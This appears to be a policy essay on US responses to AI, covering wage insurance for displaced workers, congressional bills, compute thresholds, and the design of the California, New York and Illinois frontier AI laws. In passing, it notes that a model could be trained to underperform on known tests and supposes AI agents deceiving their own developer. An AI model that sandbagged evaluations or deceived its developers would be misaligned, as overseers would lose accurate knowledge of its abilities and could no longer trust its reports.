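To get help from TAA, workers or their representatives had to petition the Labor Department to certify that foreign competition had caused the layoffs. Investigators could subpoena company records, but they still relied heavily on their own judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved about 61 percent of petitions. Fortune (2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, blames the program's failures on how hard it was to get the benefits. He and Amodei both endorsed some form of wage support in May.

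Proving that AI caused a layoff would be hard. A company may cut 50 jobs because sales fell, then use AI to avoid refilling them. It would be simpler to cover every displaced worker whose pay has fallen, whatever caused the layoff. That would cost more, but the government would save on investigators and help people sooner.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for an automation version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), with initial funding of about $700 million a year. If all of it went to wage insurance at the old average of $5,600 per person, it would reach 125,000 people. Under the slower Goldman Sachs scenario, 1.5 million people would lose their jobs to AI each year. Mittal and Manning would let the program grow as displacement rises, and suggest that taxes on large companies' AI revenue could pay for the expansion.

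Under Anthropic's framework, the government would pay for wage insurance, and levies on AI use would come only in the third tier. Windfall Trust objects that this leaves taxpayers to cover the costs of automation, and notes that Anthropic has not promised to share its equity with the public. Anthropic says it is ready to pay its fair share, but the framework does not require it to pay anything until unemployment reaches a record high.

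### Bills in Congress

Wage insurance seems to have more support among AI executives and think tanks than in Congress. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI's effects on jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly about collecting data and supporting training. It also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, as some of the bills would require.

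The bills that followed were more ambitious. According to a cosponsor's statement from Representative Casar's office, his AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and help create jobs for displaced workers. In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to make the AI industry pay for training and a stronger safety net. His office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes endorsements from union leaders and a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

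On October 23, Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would set federal minimum standards for unemployment insurance and cover more kinds of workers. Blake reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, up from the usual maximum of 26 weeks. The bill resembles Anthropic's second tier but has a lower threshold. Schumer, the Senate minority leader, is a cosponsor.

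The think tank Third Way has published an "AI Disruption Plan" that puts training first but also includes federal wage insurance. The economist Robert Litan, who helped develop some of the first American wage insurance proposals in the 1980s, now advocates "transition insurance" for workers displaced by AI.

The United States currently has no working wage insurance program to build on. The Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers when TAA's authorization lapsed in 2022, and the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Income for Older Workers* lists the wage supplement as unavailable. A trial would be fairly cheap. Paying 5,000 displaced office workers up to $20,000 each would cost at most $100 million, half of the $200 million Anthropic has committed to research on AI and the economy. If researchers varied how many people they enrolled in each city, as in the French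 experiment, they could also test whether the program created jobs or only changed who got them.

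## How a law can be written to keep up

Anthropic's unemployment tiers would let economic policy change without another vote in Congress. Legislators can do something similar for frontier models by putting the lasting duties in the statute and leaving thresholds and tests, which become outdated quickly, to a faster process. This always gives some of the legislature's power to an agency, a private body or the companies themselves.

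### Rules made by an agency

Congress often states a goal and lets an agency write the details. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposed rule, usually takes comments for a month or two, responds to the important ones, and issues a final rule that normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Anyone the rule harms can then sue.

In theory this could take six months, but the record-building that Marchant described makes it much slower. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency took more than seven years, on average, to issue a standard. The chip export office changed its rules within days in November because Congress had exempted it from most of this procedure. An AI regulator could have a similar exemption for narrow updates, such as moving a threshold, and still follow the full procedure for new duties.

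Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of its own statute. For 40 years, judges generally deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress regulated "highly capable" models and an agency took this to mean models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a court could reject that interpretation.

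But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, in which case judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. A statute that requires the commerce secretary to set the threshold by rule, and to revise it as methods improve, is much safer in court than one that relies on a vague adjective.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) recommends that a federal law let agencies set and enforce safety standards for companies. Agencies could write the standards faster by drawing on practices that developers have already promised to follow, though such standards would tend to lag behind the most careful company's practices.

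### How a compute threshold goes out of date

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. That puts it just above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold that both Anthropic and the EU use.

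Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach the same ability. If the requirement starts at C and falls by a factor of g each year, it is C / gᵗ after t years. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that it was falling about fourfold a year.

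| Rate of progress | Reduction after two years | Compute for an equally capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 3.3-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Halving every 8 months | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Fourfold a year | 16-fold | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| Halving every 5 months | 28-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ |

On Ho's central estimate, two years after a model is trained at the law's compute threshold, a developer could train an equally capable one with about an eighth of the compute, and the law would not apply to it. These estimates predate the apparent acceleration of 2026, so the compute needed may now be falling faster.

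A fixed threshold also catches more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, because developers keep using more compute. GPT-4 was probably the only model above 10²⁵ FLOP when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025. Critics of California's SB 1047 predicted both errors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A regulator can't fix both by moving the threshold, because raising it exempts more ordinary models but misses more of the efficient, dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

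Training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that does better on many problems when it has more time to think before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025).

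Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. The New York and Illinois laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but don't mention artificial data. A developer close to the threshold would have an incentive to pick the counting method that gives the lower total.

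### Yearly reviews and automatic triggers

The simplest remedy is a regular review. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to assess each year whether the law's main definitions still fit the technology, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass a bill to make them. If a problem appears a year before the next review and the bill takes nine months, as SB 53 did, the compute needed for a given ability could fall about 11-fold over those 21 months at Amodei's rate.

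The EU has a faster arrangement, in which the European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold itself. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a deadline either can extend to six. Congress can't copy this exactly because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress may not cancel an agency's decision without passing a new law, which the president can veto.

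A law can use a formula to update a threshold without a new decision each time. Every year since 2005, the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted the size at which companies must report a planned merger, in line with the country's economic output. A compute threshold could likewise fall by a set factor each year. But legislators would have to choose the factor in advance, and the estimates above range from a 3-fold to a 28-fold drop over two years.

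Legislators could instead tie duties directly to what a model can do, so that extra safeguards apply on the day it passes a given test. President Trump's June order used this method for cyber operations. No other method reacts faster, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a badly designed trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new legal duties. A developer could also train a model to do poorly on a known test, and a test can become too easy within months, as ARC-AGI-3 did.

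Congress could avoid much of this by requiring outsiders to test the models of every company above a certain size. The results would determine which further duties apply.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law on the company rather than the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration.

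American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise banks as whole institutions, because financial products change constantly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. A frontier AI developer is more like a bank, because it changes its models after release and keeps facing new attacks on them.

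Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire a saboteur. It might own two models that are more dangerous together than apart, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker model that knows unpublished facts about pathogens. Nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the developer could report on all its systems at fixed intervals and whenever it makes a decision likely to add a lot of capability.

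A company could try to escape the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labor law, and it would be fairly easy to spot in an industry with five to ten leading firms.

A spending threshold keeps up well with the leading developers, but companies that later copy them for less money are a much bigger problem. If a training run costs $1 billion today and methods improve fourfold a year, an equivalent run will cost about $63 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. A small company could then build a model as dangerous as today's best without coming near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate once dangerous abilities spread this widely. They say they have no very good answer, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

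### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed a more radical division of labor. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private companies to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies but could choose which. The companies would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would revoke the license of any that failed to achieve the outcomes it had set.

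A private regulator could change its tests in weeks and pay salaries that a government agency can't. But officials would have trouble checking its results because the worst AI accidents, unlike car crashes, are rare or have never happened. A lax regulator could therefore look successful for years. It would also have very few customers. If one firm regulated all five leading American developers and charged them equally, losing one would cost it a fifth of its revenue, so it would have a strong reason to accommodate them.

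Congress has considered a version of this. The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license private organizations to audit large developers (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

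FINRA writes its own rules, and the SEC normally has 45 days to approve or reject each one, or up to 240 in difficult cases. That is slow for AI but much quicker than most agencies' rulemaking. An AI body built the same way would find it harder to stay independent, because it would depend on a handful of firms. FINRA oversees more than 3,000, so it can risk angering any one of them.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also warns that the regulator's early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies, and that allied governments might not trust an American organization that the industry pays for. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The article therefore recommends that AI companies be allowed to pay for shared testing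 equipment, but that only neutral funders pay for defining what counts as safe.

### Codes of practice and expiry dates

The EU's AI Act states the duties of developers of general-purpose AI in broad terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly a thousand participants, including the developers. They started in September 2024 and published the code in July 2025. This took nine months, less than a quarter of the time the Act took, but the code missed its May deadline.

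Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Following the code gives them a straightforward way to show compliance, and those that refuse must show it some other way. This arrangement gives companies a reason to help write workable rules, but also an opportunity to weaken them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaching the Act's duties until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will enforce them.

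CSIS notes that the EU also addresses threshold drift by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. This covers efficient models that a fixed threshold would exclude, but it requires officials to judge models individually.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so legislators have to reconsider it. The government based its phone records program on a section of the PATRIOT Act that was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and that deadline helped force Congress to end the program.

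Congress sometimes lets useful laws lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits over sharing data about cyberattacks. It expired on September 30, 2025, and a government shutdown delayed its renewal until mid-November. If an AI law expired the same way, there might be nobody with the power to stop a dangerous model. It would be safer to put expiry dates on thresholds and emergency powers than on the basic duties to test and report.

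### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have already tried several of these devices. Their laws share most definitions. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

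| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| How the details can change | Legislature, on yearly advice | New state office can add reporting rules | Legislature, on yearly advice |
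| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Of the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, only California's SB 53 is in force. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 dropped two requirements from the state's earlier bill, SB 1047: annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. New York has since adopted the deadline, and Illinois has adopted both the deadline and the audits. States can thus tighten a law in steps, even when the first state to act wasn't ready for the full version.

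New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban, but it has the most adaptable provisions of the three laws. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and the developers share the cost of running it. But the 10²⁶ threshold is in the statute itself, and the law gives the office no express power to change it.

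The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor it has a financial interest in and from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. However, the developer chooses the auditor, and the audit covers whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

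All three laws keep up partly by letting companies write the technical content. A developer can revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. However, this flexibility also lets a company weaken its own commitments without breaking the law.

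The definition of an incident is a more basic weakness, because a short deadline does little good if developers never have to report the most informative events. In New York and Illinois, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not count either, unless it caused a catastrophe or the agents had deceived their own developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

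### California's first year

In November, the Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving government bodies ways to verify it.

The report by Ziosi and colleagues treats California's law as unfinished because the state still has to decide which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They expect these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also conclude that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

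So far, states have done more to trust developers than to verify what they report. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether outsiders assessed their models, but doesn't require them to hire any. According to CSIS, California legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025 and then removed it. The first state-required audits will take place in Illinois, more than a year from now. Still, California had a law in force while the models it covers were changing, and Congress can learn from the state's mistakes.

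### Federal preemption of state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also threatened states' federal funding. Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop the three frontier laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that.

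The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that a state law may not burden that trade far more than it benefits the state's own residents. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that frontier AI bills like those in California and New York risk doing this because they govern models sold nationwide. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. The Supreme Court was unsympathetic to a similar complaint in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states.

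The practical case for a single federal law is stronger. A small state office has no access to classified intelligence and will struggle to hire experts. Voters in the other 47 states had no say in rules that affect the models they use. If states started counting compute differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls state frontier AI laws "substantially harmonized" and concludes that they have become a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. New York's rulemaking could later make them diverge.

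The greatest danger in preemption is the coverage gap Khan warned about. Suppose Congress passed a law in March 2027 that overrode state law immediately and gave the new regulator 18 months to write its rules. SB 53's reporting duties would end that March, the Illinois audits due in 2028 would never start, and nothing would replace them until September 2028. If the regulator ran late, as CISA did with cyber reporting, the gap would be longer. Preemption would also worsen the pacing problem in the long run, because states could no longer pass their own laws to make up for an outdated federal one.

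Congress could instead let each state duty continue until the matching federal one is working. Illinois already has a similar design. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal law as equivalent if the law's reporting and audit requirements are at least roughly as strict. A developer may then comply with the federal law in place of the state one, but breaking the federal rules is also a violation in Illinois. If the federal rules stop meeting the conditions, the agency must update its guidance. New York has a similar provision that covers only incident reports.

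### Flexibility and arbitrary power

The most serious objection to all these devices is that adaptable rules give officials discretion. If officials can easily change what the law requires, a company's prospects depend on who they are and whether they like the company. The June letter to Anthropic was about as flexible as regulation can be. The same flexibility helps a well-connected company that wants an exemption. A fixed rule may be crude, but developers can plan for it and a judge can tell whether someone broke it.

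Experts also move between the industry and the bodies that would oversee it. One contributor to Carnegie's guide now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Ball, who advised on the guide, wrote about entity-based regulation, then joined the White House science office, and is now at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they mean that the people who know enough to update a frontier law will often have worked for a company it covers, or will soon work for one.

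Officials still exercise discretion under rigid laws. When no statute fits a new danger, they stretch one meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. A law that grants limited discretion is therefore better compared with the discretion officials would otherwise improvise than with no discretion at all.

Legislators can limit a regulator's power to change the rules without making the law too slow. They could let the regulator move a compute threshold only within a range, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and require any change to apply to every developer in the same position. They could also let an urgent change take effect immediately but lapse after six months unless the regulator completes the full procedure with public comment. The regulator would then have to defend the change while people still remembered the reasons for it.

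Courts are more likely to correct a rule that is too strict than one that has become too weak, because the industry has a reason to sue only over the first. Massachusetts and other states did challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the agency had not given a lawful reason for refusing. But that was eight years after environmental groups and others had petitioned the agency to act. To shorten such delays, a frontier AI law could let state attorneys general petition for an update and give the regulator 60 days to grant it or explain its refusal to a court.
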